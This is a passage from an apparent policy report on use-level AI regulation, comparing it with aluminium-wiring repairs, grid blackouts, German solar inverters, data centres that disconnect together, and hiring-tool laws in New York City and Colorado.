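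In April 1974 a fire in Hampton Bays, New York, killed two people, and fire officials traced it to an overheated aluminium connection at an outlet. The Bureau tested 24 terminals from a house fire there and found 12 so loose that it could hardly get a stable reading. That summer a newspaper article about the hazard prompted 404 calls to the CPSC from the New York area, and 179 of the callers described burned insulation, scorched walls or similar damage. Because the callers were self-selected, their reports are evidence that the problem was real but can't be used to estimate how common it was.

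The CPSC later commissioned a survey of homes from the Franklin Research Institute. According to the CPSC's *Repairing Aluminum Wiring* (2011), aluminium-wired homes built before 1972 were 55 times as likely as copper-wired homes to have at least one outlet connection in "Fire Hazard Conditions". Franklin counted an outlet if its cover-plate screws reached 149°C, if it gave off sparks, or if the material around it was charred.

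This is much better evidence than the earlier ratio because it rests on defined conditions, but people often misread it. Most of these conditions can occur without a fire, so it doesn't mean that aluminium-wired homes had 55 times as many fires. It also doesn't give the absolute risk, which may have been small. UL's 1972 survey of inspectors suggested an average of 40 fires a year from aluminium connections, against about 660,000 residential fires of all kinds, though the inspectors were mostly answering from memory. The Franklin survey also left out splices and directly wired appliances, which can fail in the same way.

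### New parts and old houses

UL tightened its requirements for wire in 1970. In July 1971 it announced that in September it would withdraw approval from every outlet and switch then sold for aluminium wire. It listed the first replacements, marked CO/ALR, in June 1972, and the first wire under its revised standard that September. The new outlets had larger brass screws, larger contact plates and restraints that held the wire in place. UL now tested them with the screws tightened only loosely, to 6 inch-pounds, and added bending and vibration to the tests.

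These changes took effect quickly because many local rules required listed parts. For most of a year no outlet on the market had UL's approval for aluminium, so the wiring became illegal in those places without new legislation. Other places acted on their own, such as Huntington Beach, which banned aluminium branch wiring in September 1970, ten months before UL's announcement.

The new outlets did well in the laboratory. The Bureau examined two that UL had run at 53 amperes for more than 4,000 cycles each, and their average resistance was at most 0.04 milliohms higher than that of new connections. Both were connected to old-type wire, and Rabinow had little doubt that installing such outlets would make existing houses safer.

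The CPSC is less confident in CO/ALR outlets. It accepts that they perform better than ordinary ones, but reports that some failed in laboratory tests that simulated normal use with the kind of wire found in existing homes. An outlet can therefore pass its own standard and still be a poor match for older wire. CO/ALR outlets are also unavailable for some connections, such as ceiling lights, so the agency calls them "at best, an incomplete repair".

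The CPSC accepts three permanent repairs. The best is to rewire the house with copper, which is often too expensive. The second is to join a short piece of copper to every aluminium wire end with a COPALUM connector, which a trained electrician crimps with about 10,000 pounds of force. Where COPALUM isn't available, the agency suggests AlumiConn, a newer connector that uses set screws. It rejects the cheap twist-on connectors that some electricians recommend, because many overheated severely in tests and they may fail more often than the original connections.

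More than 20 years after COPALUM came on the market, the repair had helped "tens of thousands" of consumers, which suggests that it reached at most a few per cent of the 2 million homes. Some other owners must have rewired or moved to newer houses.

### The Anaconda case

New standards for parts did not fix wire already in the walls. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which began work in 1973, tried to address both new parts and existing wiring. In November 1975 it invited proposals for a mandatory federal standard for the "aluminum wire system", covering the wire and everything connected to it. Kaiser Aluminum, a wire manufacturer, sued two months later to stop the agency publicising the hazard. A federal judge in Delaware agreed with Kaiser that aluminium wiring was not a "consumer product" and so was outside the agency's authority. An appeals court reversed that ruling in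 1978, in *Kaiser Aluminum & Chemical Corp. v. U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*.

By then the CPSC had brought a larger case of its own, suing 26 companies in October 1977, 16 that made wire and 10 that made outlets and other devices. It told Congress the next year that it wanted a court to declare the older systems imminently hazardous and order the industry to warn the public and repair the homes.

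Judge Leventhal's opinion in the D.C. Circuit case *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. Anaconda Company* (1979) began with the agency's own account of the hazard, which was that it came from the design or installation of the system and not from a defect in any one part. That account weakened the agency's case for an order against an imminent hazard, because the agency had to show that the hazardous thing was itself a consumer product, and here it was the wiring system as a whole. The law set a lower bar for investigating a hazard or writing standards to reduce it. For those, the hazard only had to be "associated with" a consumer product, and an outlet might be enough.

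Congress had not given the agency authority over housing, so the agency could not regulate a wiring system that a buyer acquired as part of a house unless companies customarily sold such systems to consumers separately. At oral argument, the judges asked the agency's lawyer which parts of a house it could not regulate under its own theory. The lawyer struggled to name one, suggesting a two-by-four and then a brick. The judges worried that such a broad reading would intrude on local building regulation.

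The court thought separate sales on that scale unlikely, but it didn't rule that the wiring was outside the agency's reach. It sent the case back to the lower court to check whether the agency had made the necessary findings. Under the decision, the agency could still investigate and set standards, provided that at least one component was a consumer product. But the decision made it harder to compel repairs, which people living with the old wiring needed. In 2011 the CPSC was still advising owners to hire an electrician.

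### Responsibility for the connection

The court also noted that, under the statute, the manufacturer of a house's wiring system was the electrical contractor who assembled it. It left open whether the companies that made the parts were also manufacturers of the system.

The 1974 hearings had shown the same confusion. Two electrical officials from the Los Angeles schools blamed wire makers for not educating users, outlet makers for unsuitable terminals and contractors for poor work. One added that inspectors could not check everything. Whitaker had no opinion on who should correct the problems.

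UL had considered the combination, and had approved outlets for use with aluminium wire. But no organisation had a duty to find out how those connections, made by ordinary electricians, would hold up over years of use, or to repair them if they failed. The Virginia Electric Power Company, which ran its own lines, found when it first used aluminium that copper connectors were unsuitable, and it solved the problem with new designs and techniques. In houses, the failures were scattered among owners who had no reason to tell each other about them, which is a problem for the last of the five conditions for use-level rules. When Huntington Beach surveyed the affected neighbourhoods, it found far more trouble than residents had reported. Several other cities recognised the cause of their own electrical problems only after Huntington Beach's fire department contacted them.

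New tests for wire and outlets, better installation instructions and local enforcement dealt with the problem in new houses about four years after the first complaints reached UL. The remedy involved no rules about power stations, and the same supply ran safely through copper wiring, so the case does not support regulating electricity at the source.

The closest parallel in AI is a product that one company assembles from another company's model and a third company's software, after the model and the software have each passed their own tests. The aluminium episode is a reason to make someone test the assembled product under ordinary, careless use and be responsible for it after the sale. A use-level rule could impose both duties without regulating the model.

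## Blackouts, solar inverters and data centres: hazards to the whole grid

Unlike a bad aluminium connection, which endangers one house at a time, a grid failure can affect several states at once. Sometimes the cause is thousands of properly working devices doing the same thing at the same moment. American and European regulators have had to deal with failures on this scale since 1965. In December 2026, US regulators were still considering the newest hazard, in which large data centres disconnect from the grid together.

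### Supply, demand and frequency

Power lines store almost no energy, so power stations must at every moment produce as much electricity as customers are using, plus a little to cover losses along the way. Much of it comes from heavy rotating generators, and all such machines on a connected grid turn in step. Their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe.

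When a power station fails, customers keep drawing power. The remaining generators supply the missing energy from their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When a large customer disconnects, the generators carry less load, so they speed up and the frequency rises. Anyone with a suitable meter can check the balance between supply and demand from an ordinary outlet, because the frequency is nearly the same everywhere on the grid.

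Engineers can estimate how fast it will change:

initial change per second = (normal frequency × power imbalance) ÷ (2 × energy in the rotating machines)

Suppose a grid's machines hold 500 gigajoules of energy and a station producing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, fails. A gigawatt is a gigajoule per second, so the frequency starts to fall from 60 hertz at a rate of 60 × 1 ÷ (2 × 500) = 0.06 hertz per second. At that rate it would reach 59.5 hertz in about eight seconds. At that frequency, automatic switches in parts of the eastern United States start cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

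Eight seconds is too short for a person in a control room to work out what has happened. Grid operators therefore keep a reserve of generators that run below full output and automatically raise or lower it as the frequency changes. Planners size the reserve for the largest sudden loss they consider credible, often the failure of one or two big power stations. A larger loss can cause further losses, because generators and lines disconnect automatically to avoid damage when conditions move too far from normal.

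### The blackouts of 1965 and 2003

On the evening of November 9, 1965, a relay near Niagara Falls disconnected one of five lines that carried hydroelectric power towards Toronto. A relay opens a line's switches when it detects a problem. Engineers had set this one two years earlier to act well below the line's capacity, and normal power flow had since risen to that level. The other four lines took on the extra power and disconnected within seconds. Power that had been going north surged into New York State instead, and the grid broke apart. About 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States lost electricity, some for as long as 13 hours.

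The Federal Power Commission investigated and found that the relay had operated correctly at its setting, which was too low for the power the line had come to carry. Members of Congress proposed federal reliability laws, but none passed. In 1968 the utilities set up their own council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote operating standards. Compliance was voluntary, and NERC could not fine a utility that ignored the standards.

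This arrangement lasted until August 14, 2003. That afternoon, three high-voltage lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees within 40 minutes. Lines heat up and stretch as they carry more current, but all three were within their rated limits. They hit the trees because the utility, FirstEnergy, had let the trees grow too tall. The alarm software in its control room had also failed, so its operators didn't realise how weak their system had become. Other lines picked up the load, and relays on some of them reacted to the heavy flow as if it were a short circuit. Most of the collapse then took a few minutes. About 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power, more than 500 generating units shut down, and estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

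A joint US-Canadian task force blamed FirstEnergy for misunderstanding its own system, failing to monitor it and failing to keep trees clear of its power lines. It also criticised the regional organisation that should have helped FirstEnergy see the problem. Several of these failures broke NERC's standards, but nobody could penalise them. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory.

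In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity, to certify a national body to write reliability standards. According to FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006, reviews each standard NERC proposes, and can order it to write new ones by a deadline; once FERC approves a standard, either body can enforce it. That authority covers "each user, owner or operator" of the high-voltage grid, according to a presentation by NERC (2026).

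The United States does have a federal safety law for electricity, but it covers the grid rather than appliances such as toasters. Complying with it takes a lot of work. When FERC approved the first 83 standards in 2007, it estimated that the paperwork would take 1.25 million hours. Its more recent estimate is 1.1 million hours, equivalent to more than 500 people working full time for a year.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

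Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts to the alternating current that the grid uses. German technical rules of 2005 and 2006 required the inverters of small solar systems to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. A high frequency means that there is too much generation, so the rule seemed sensible. In *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, the testing company DNV considers the rule appropriate for a single system, even in hindsight.

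At the end of 2005 Germany had about 2 gigawatts of solar power. Continental Europe keeps a fast reserve of 3 gigawatts, enough to cover the simultaneous failure of its two largest generating units. If every German solar panel had switched off at once, the reserve could have covered the loss.

Then generous subsidies produced a boom, and by the end of 2011 the country had about 25 gigawatts. Some of that was in larger systems under different rules, and panels across a country never all reach full output together. Suppose, then, that on a sunny day the inverters with the 50.2 hertz setting were supplying 10 gigawatts. If the frequency reached the limit, Europe would lose all of it in a fraction of a second:

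10 − 3 = 7 gigawatts not covered by the reserve.

This slightly exaggerates the shortfall, because at 50.2 hertz the reserve generators would already have reduced their output by up to 3 gigawatts, and they could reverse that reduction before adding the usual 3 gigawatts. But a swing of 6 gigawatts would still leave Europe 4 gigawatts short, so a minor excess of power would have become a serious shortage. It would take 300,000 solar installations of 10 kilowatts each to use up the 3-gigawatt reserve, and by 2011 Germany had about a million installations of all sizes.

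If the inverters all reconnected at once when the frequency recovered, they could push it back over 50.2 hertz and switch off again. DNV reports that engineers call this the "yo-yo effect".

The frequency rarely gets that high, but it had done so recently. On November 4, 2006, a German utility switched off a power line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass, and the European grid split into three parts. In the north-eastern part, which had too much generation, the frequency briefly exceeded 51 hertz. It was about ten at night, so no solar panels were producing electricity.

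Laboratory tests did not reveal the problem because each inverter did what the rule required. A tester who raised the frequency to 50.2 hertz and watched the inverter switch off would have recorded a pass. DNV argues that tests connecting real devices to a simulated grid would have exposed the danger. That is probably true, though DNV has an interest in selling tests, and these may not have been necessary. Anyone who multiplied the number of installations by their output and compared the result with the reserve could have seen the danger. The rule had been written for a single system, and the people approving inverters had no duty to make that calculation.

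From 2012, Germany required inverters in new systems to reduce their output gradually above 50.2 hertz, by 40% for each further hertz, and to stay connected until 51.5 hertz, instead of switching off at 50.2 hertz. At 50.3 hertz, the 10 gigawatts in the earlier example would fall by 4%, or 0.4 gigawatts, which the reserve could easily handle.

This did not fix the inverters already on roofs. In July 2012 the government issued the System Stability Ordinance, which required changes to about 315,000 existing systems, mostly those above 10 kilowatts. Technicians could either reprogram an inverter to reduce its output gradually or give it a different switch-off frequency from its neighbours, so that the inverters would not all disconnect at once. Estimates of the total cost ranged from about €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per system.

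The ordinance made grid operators responsible for arranging the work and spread the cost among electricity customers. American owners of aluminium wiring had to arrange and pay for their own repairs, and few did. The two cases differed partly because an owner who ignored bad wiring mainly risked their own house, while a German owner who ignored their inverter risked everyone's power supply and had almost no personal reason to fix it.

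### Data centres that disconnect together

Data centres have produced a similar problem in reverse, since they take power from the grid instead of supplying it. A short circuit on a transmission line lowers the voltage nearby until switches isolate the line, usually in less than a tenth of a second. Lamps may flicker, but computers tolerate such dips badly, so a data centre has batteries that take over at once and generators that can follow. Its owner can set the controls to disconnect from the grid at the first disturbance, which is a good precaution from the owner's point of view.

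On July 10, 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The line's switches automatically closed again several times, because most faults clear by themselves, but this one was permanent and each attempt caused another voltage dip. NERC's investigators counted six dips in 82 seconds. Many of the data centres had controls that switched them to backup power after three dips within a minute, and they stayed on it until somebody reconnected them by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of load that its operators had expected to remain connected.

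A second loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in the same area on February 17, 2025. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has also logged a number of occasions when data centres and cryptocurrency mines disconnected during ordinary faults, according to E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers*.

The largest came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a conductor on another 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia pulled out of its metal sleeve. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion. Dominion apparently thought badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat, a fault similar to the one in aluminium-wired houses. The protective switches isolated the fault within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second, and then tried to reconnect the line.

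Within half a minute, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts had moved to backup power. The loss of load raised the voltage on the surrounding lines, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the official total of about 3,800 megawatts. The frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, compared with 60.047 in 2024. McLaughlin reported for Reuters that people could detect the voltage disturbance from Washington to Chicago.

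PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, told power stations to reduce their output and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC's standard allows. The data centres had reconnected within half an hour, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

No data-centre disconnection has yet caused a major blackout, so the case for new rules depends on how fast these loads are growing. The July 2026 loss was two and a half times the size of the one two years earlier. The Texas grid can withstand less sudden loss because it is separate and much smaller. ERCOT has estimated that losing more than about 2,600 megawatts at once could push the frequency there to a dangerous level, and a loss of 3,800 megawatts would be well above that threshold.

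PJM's staff blamed the data centres' settings. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, told the committee's August meeting that the switches had cleared the fault normally and that the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" when that happens. He compared them to wind and solar inverters, which used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of their settings. PJM and its members agreed on voluntary guidelines for those inverters in 2019. Engineers call the ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance "ride-through".

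### The 2026 alert and the proposed register

NERC's first response was advice. In September 2025 it sent utilities and grid operators a Level 2 alert, which recommended ways to connect and study large loads. The replies showed that most of them lacked adequate procedures. On May 4, 2026, NERC followed with a Level 3 alert, its strongest kind. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions:

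1. Collect detailed data on each large computing load, including the voltages at which it will disconnect and reconnect, and build them into models of the grid.
2. Study how much more load each area can take, and what would happen if many data centres dropped off together.
3. Repeat the studies when a data centre grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different kind of work.
4. Test a new site before it goes into regular service, if possible by raising and lowering its voltage by 10%.
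5. Make sure that an ordinary fault doesn't cut off these loads, and work with their owners to improve ride-through.
6. Install recorders that capture what each site does during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication with the sites, so that grid operators can give instructions in an emergency.

The alert had two weaknesses. First, it went to utilities and grid operators rather than to the data centres, which NERC had not registered and whose settings were the main problem. Second, the actions it called for were not binding. Recipients had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3, but NERC told them they would face no penalties for leaving the actions undone. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) later overstated the legal force of these actions by saying that companies "must implement" them.

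Meanwhile, NERC had begun to bring the data centres under its mandatory standards. In April it proposed a new category, the "Computational Load Entity". Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* gives the original threshold as 20 megawatts of load connected at 60,000 volts. After industry comments, NERC raised this to 50 megawatts and 100,000 volts, and split the category into owners and operators of computing sites. Companies above the threshold would have to register and take on their own legal duties.

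On July 16, six days before the largest disconnection, FERC ordered NERC to file the registration rules and the first standards by the end of the year, because it wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered. In August NERC (2026) published three draft standards for comment. The first covers connecting and modelling the loads, the second covers the data and communications that grid operators need, and the third covers protective equipment and the recording of disturbances.

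Even the mandatory standards will not immediately stop data centres from disconnecting. Wharton told PJM's committee that the first set would have no minimum ride-through requirement. NERC expects to add one in 2027. Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026) quotes another PJM executive, David Souder, as saying such requirements need to be in place before the loads connect. The German retrofit suggests Souder is right, since changing a setting at the factory is much easier than sending technicians to 315,000 buildings.

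Texas is trying to move sooner. Under a plan described by E&E News, the grid operator could order a data centre that fails its ride-through requirements to disconnect until it complies. Supporters of the industry object that redesigning the facilities would cost billions of dollars and take years. This objection is stronger for existing sites, whose owners built them under the old rules, than for planned ones.

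By October the national proposal was close to adoption but still needed approval from NERC's board and the federal government (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, and PJM submitted a separate one (Patel, December 2, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The decision now rests with FERC. In August Texas RE, NERC's regional body for Texas, estimated that approval would come in the first quarter of 2027.

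### Rules for the appliance and duties for the grid

The data centres do not meet the last of the five conditions for a use-level rule, that the harm is visible one use at a time. The owner of any site who checked its records for July 22, 2026 would have found that the batteries took over, the computers kept running and no customer noticed anything, even though the grid lost 3,800 megawatts. The German inverters also passed their tests, and the Niagara relay and the Ohio lines were within their settings and ratings when the trouble began.

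Better testing of single devices would therefore have missed much of the danger, which depended on how many units would respond alike and how much reserve the grid had. Regulators gave organisations responsible for the whole grid the job of collecting those numbers and the power to act on them. Regulators also kept the older rules, so laboratories still test a toaster's insulation in the same way, regardless of what NERC requires of power companies.

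The remedies depended on the size of the units. NERC can register the owners of a few hundred or thousand large sites and hold each one responsible. A 50-megawatt threshold would have been useless in Germany, where it would take 5,000 ten-kilowatt rooftop systems to reach it and no single owner had much effect on the grid, so the government changed the standard for inverters. This was still a product rule, but people who had studied the whole grid wrote it.

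Germany's experience also shows that a regulator can create a new hazard by imposing the same precaution on everyone if it considers only what the precaution does in one place. The official standard made the inverters switch off together. If their makers had chosen different switch-off points, the inverters would have disconnected a few at a time, which would have been less dangerous.

General-purpose AI models could fail in a similar way. If a hospital, a bank and several thousand other businesses use products built on the same model, an update from the developer could introduce the same error into all of them on the same day. A regulator could collect incident reports from the businesses, require the developer to test updates before releasing them, or do both. Only the testing requirement would be a rule on the model itself. The regulator would also find it harder to detect a failure than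 a grid operator does. A grid operator can tell from the frequency within seconds that something is wrong, but no comparable measurement covers every product built on an AI model.

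## Hiring software in New York City: a rule aimed at one use

Bias in hiring meets the five conditions for a use-level rule about as well as any harm from AI does, so it should be an easy case for this kind of rule. New York City passed a law covering only this use of AI in 2021, and academics and state auditors have since examined it. The law's results have been poor, but for reasons that have little to do with the choice to regulate a use.

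### Why testing the model can't settle the question

US law forbids deliberate discrimination. It also restricts practices that look neutral but reject one group much more often than another, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

Suppose a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model scores 100 men and 100 women from 0 to 100. It scores 52 men and 48 women above 50, and 20 men and 12 women above 80. An employer with many vacancies interviews everyone above 50, so it selects women at 48 ÷ 52 = 0.92 times the rate for men. An employer with few vacancies interviews only those above 80, and that ratio falls to 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60. The model, the CVs and the scores are the same in both cases.

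Whether a difference in selection rates can be justified also depends on the job. A tool that favours people with forklift experience will probably select more men, which an employer might be able to justify when hiring for a warehouse but not for an accounts department.

The model's developer could still run some useful tests, such as submitting identical CVs under male and female names. A difference in the scores would be a warning to every employer. But equal scores wouldn't show that any particular employer hires fairly, because the developer usually doesn't know that employer's cut-off, criteria or applicants.

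### What Local Law 144 requires

The statute and its final rule, collected in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), put the duty on employers and employment agencies. They apply to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if that output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement about whom to hire or promote. This includes early-stage screening but not searches for people who haven't yet applied, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

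An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor normally works from records of how the tool has treated real applicants, and calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the ratio for women is 47.0 ÷ 48.0 = 0.98. The auditor must repeat the calculation for race and ethnicity, and then for combinations with sex. Some of the combined figures in the example look worse:

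| Group (none Hispanic or Latino) | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Employers pay attention to 0.8 because of the "four-fifths rule", a federal rule of thumb that treats a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. Only the last group falls below 0.8, and its ratio means little because the group had only 17 applicants. Selecting one more of these women would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The city's rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is statistically reasonable but can hide how the tool treats the smallest minorities.

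For tools that only give scores, the auditor compares how many people in each group score above the median. This can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. In the earlier example the median is 50, so the auditor would report a ratio of 0.92 even for the employer whose choice of interviewees gives a ratio of 0.60.

Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and say which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using a tool for a full year without an audit could cost an employer a little under $550,000.

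An employer whose audit comes out badly has no duty under this law to do anything except publish it.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

Enforcement began in July 2023. That autumn, researchers from Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society had 155 students search for the required documents as a job applicant might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports the results. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about any documents the search had missed, which turned up two more audits.

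The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some probably used no such software, and others may have emailed their notices, which the students could not see because they didn't apply. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs. The researchers' main point is that an outsider can't distinguish an employer with nothing to report from one that is hiding something, a situation they call "null compliance".

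Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 has a strong reason to do this, since publishing the figure could help someone sue for discrimination, while withholding it risks a fine of at most $1,500 a day if the city notices. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

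### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The largest loophole is the definition of "substantially". Under the final rule, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The law doesn't cover an employer that says its recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight. It could therefore require an audit from one company but not from another that uses the same software on the same applicant.

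Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody outside a company can easily check such a statement. One company in the wider sample published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered.

Another weakness is that the required audit may mostly measure a tool's effect on other companies' applicants, when the reason for regulating employers is that the effect on their own applicants matters. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from many companies, as long as the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Under the city's guidance, these companies need not have been hiring for the same kind of job. A law firm's published audit could therefore consist mostly of results from warehouses and shops.

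### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement of the rule from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had relied on complaints, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) notes that it received very few. The Comptroller's auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's general helpline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

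The auditors also repeated the city's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations in the same material where the city had found one problem. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 names came from published lists of companies that had already posted audits. The review therefore did not cover employers that had posted none, where one would expect the worst violations.

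The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, and without those two steps better handling of complaints will probably achieve little. (Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business.)

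Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a larger budget and staff, a new data-analysis division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to list their hiring tools.

### A well-aimed rule, weakly written

A rule can fail because legislators aimed it at the wrong place. Indoor wiring rules, for example, could not have saved the lineman John Feeks. Even a well-aimed rule can fail if legislators write it loosely or officials don't enforce it. Critics of use-level rules sometimes cite failures of drafting or enforcement as if the rule had been aimed at the wrong place.

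One way to tell them apart is to ask whether fixing the rule would move the duty to someone else. For Local Law 144 it mostly would not, because the changes proposed in *Null Compliance* would all leave the duty with the employer. The paper recommends covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. It also suggests a common register of audits, a minimum impact ratio, and publication of the same figures for human recruiters, since applicants can't otherwise know whether recruiters are any fairer than the software. Working phone lines and random inspections would help too, but a test of the underlying language model would add little.

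Part of the problem lies with the vendors. Most employers rent their tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's software and training data. The city's rules don't solve this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Requiring vendors to cooperate would be a sensible addition. This would still be a use-level rule, because it would apply to companies that sell hiring software and not to everyone who trains a model.

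### Colorado's broader law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was more ambitious. It covered important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care, much like the EU's list of high-risk uses, and required businesses to take steps to prevent discrimination by their AI systems. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that legislators postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27. In May, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies from January 1, 2027.

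The new law covers a similar range of decisions but concentrates on informing people. The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) summarises the duties. Developers of decision tools must tell their customers about intended uses, known limitations and training data. An employer must tell applicants about the tool in advance. If the employer rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it, and the applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Individuals can't sue under the law. The state attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must usually give businesses 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

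Colorado has largely closed New York's main loophole. Its law applies when a tool's output has more than a trivial influence on the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that, under rules adopted on November 19, the state presumes such influence if the tool ranks or scores a person and the employer looks at the result. An employer that claims its recruiters decided independently has to produce evidence, such as what else they looked at and whether they had the authority to disagree with the tool.

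But Colorado's new law seems weaker on outcomes than both New York's law and the one it replaced. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a shift from the technology to its real-world results. That description is hard to reconcile with the revision's replacement of the duty to prevent discrimination with notices and explanations. A rejected applicant may learn why the tool gave her a low score, but not whether it gave low scores to women in general. To find that out, someone has to add up the employer's decisions, as New York's auditors do.

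Enforcement is also uncertain. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise isn't binding and leaves the key terms undefined. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

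### Ordinary discrimination law

Discrimination in hiring was illegal long before employers used AI and remains so, so a sceptic might ask why a special law is necessary. Local Law 144 preserves applicants' right to sue, and the city refers claims of actual discrimination to its Commission on Human Rights. General law also covers some cases that Local Law 144 misses. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. A New York bias audit would not have detected the age bias, because it covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

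The ban on discrimination applies whether or not an employer uses AI, but violations are hard to prove. Applicants often don't know that software was involved, and the employer or its vendor holds the figures that would reveal a pattern. Federal agencies can demand those figures, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to states and private lawsuits. Audit and notice rules are therefore most useful as a supplement to discrimination law, provided that employers can't avoid them by describing their own tools as unimportant.

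Two states are now combining the approaches. Since January 2026 Illinois has treated it as a civil-rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use AI in employment decisions without telling employees. In June it postponed its detailed rules on notice. Connecticut has passed a law under which an employer can't defend itself by blaming the software, but courts may take the employer's testing for bias into account. Cunningham and Witt describe both laws. Connecticut's notice requirements start in October 2027. Its provision on testing addresses a problem New York's rule created, because it gives employers some legal benefit from finding out whether their tools are biased.

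## Britain and the European Union: regimes that began with uses

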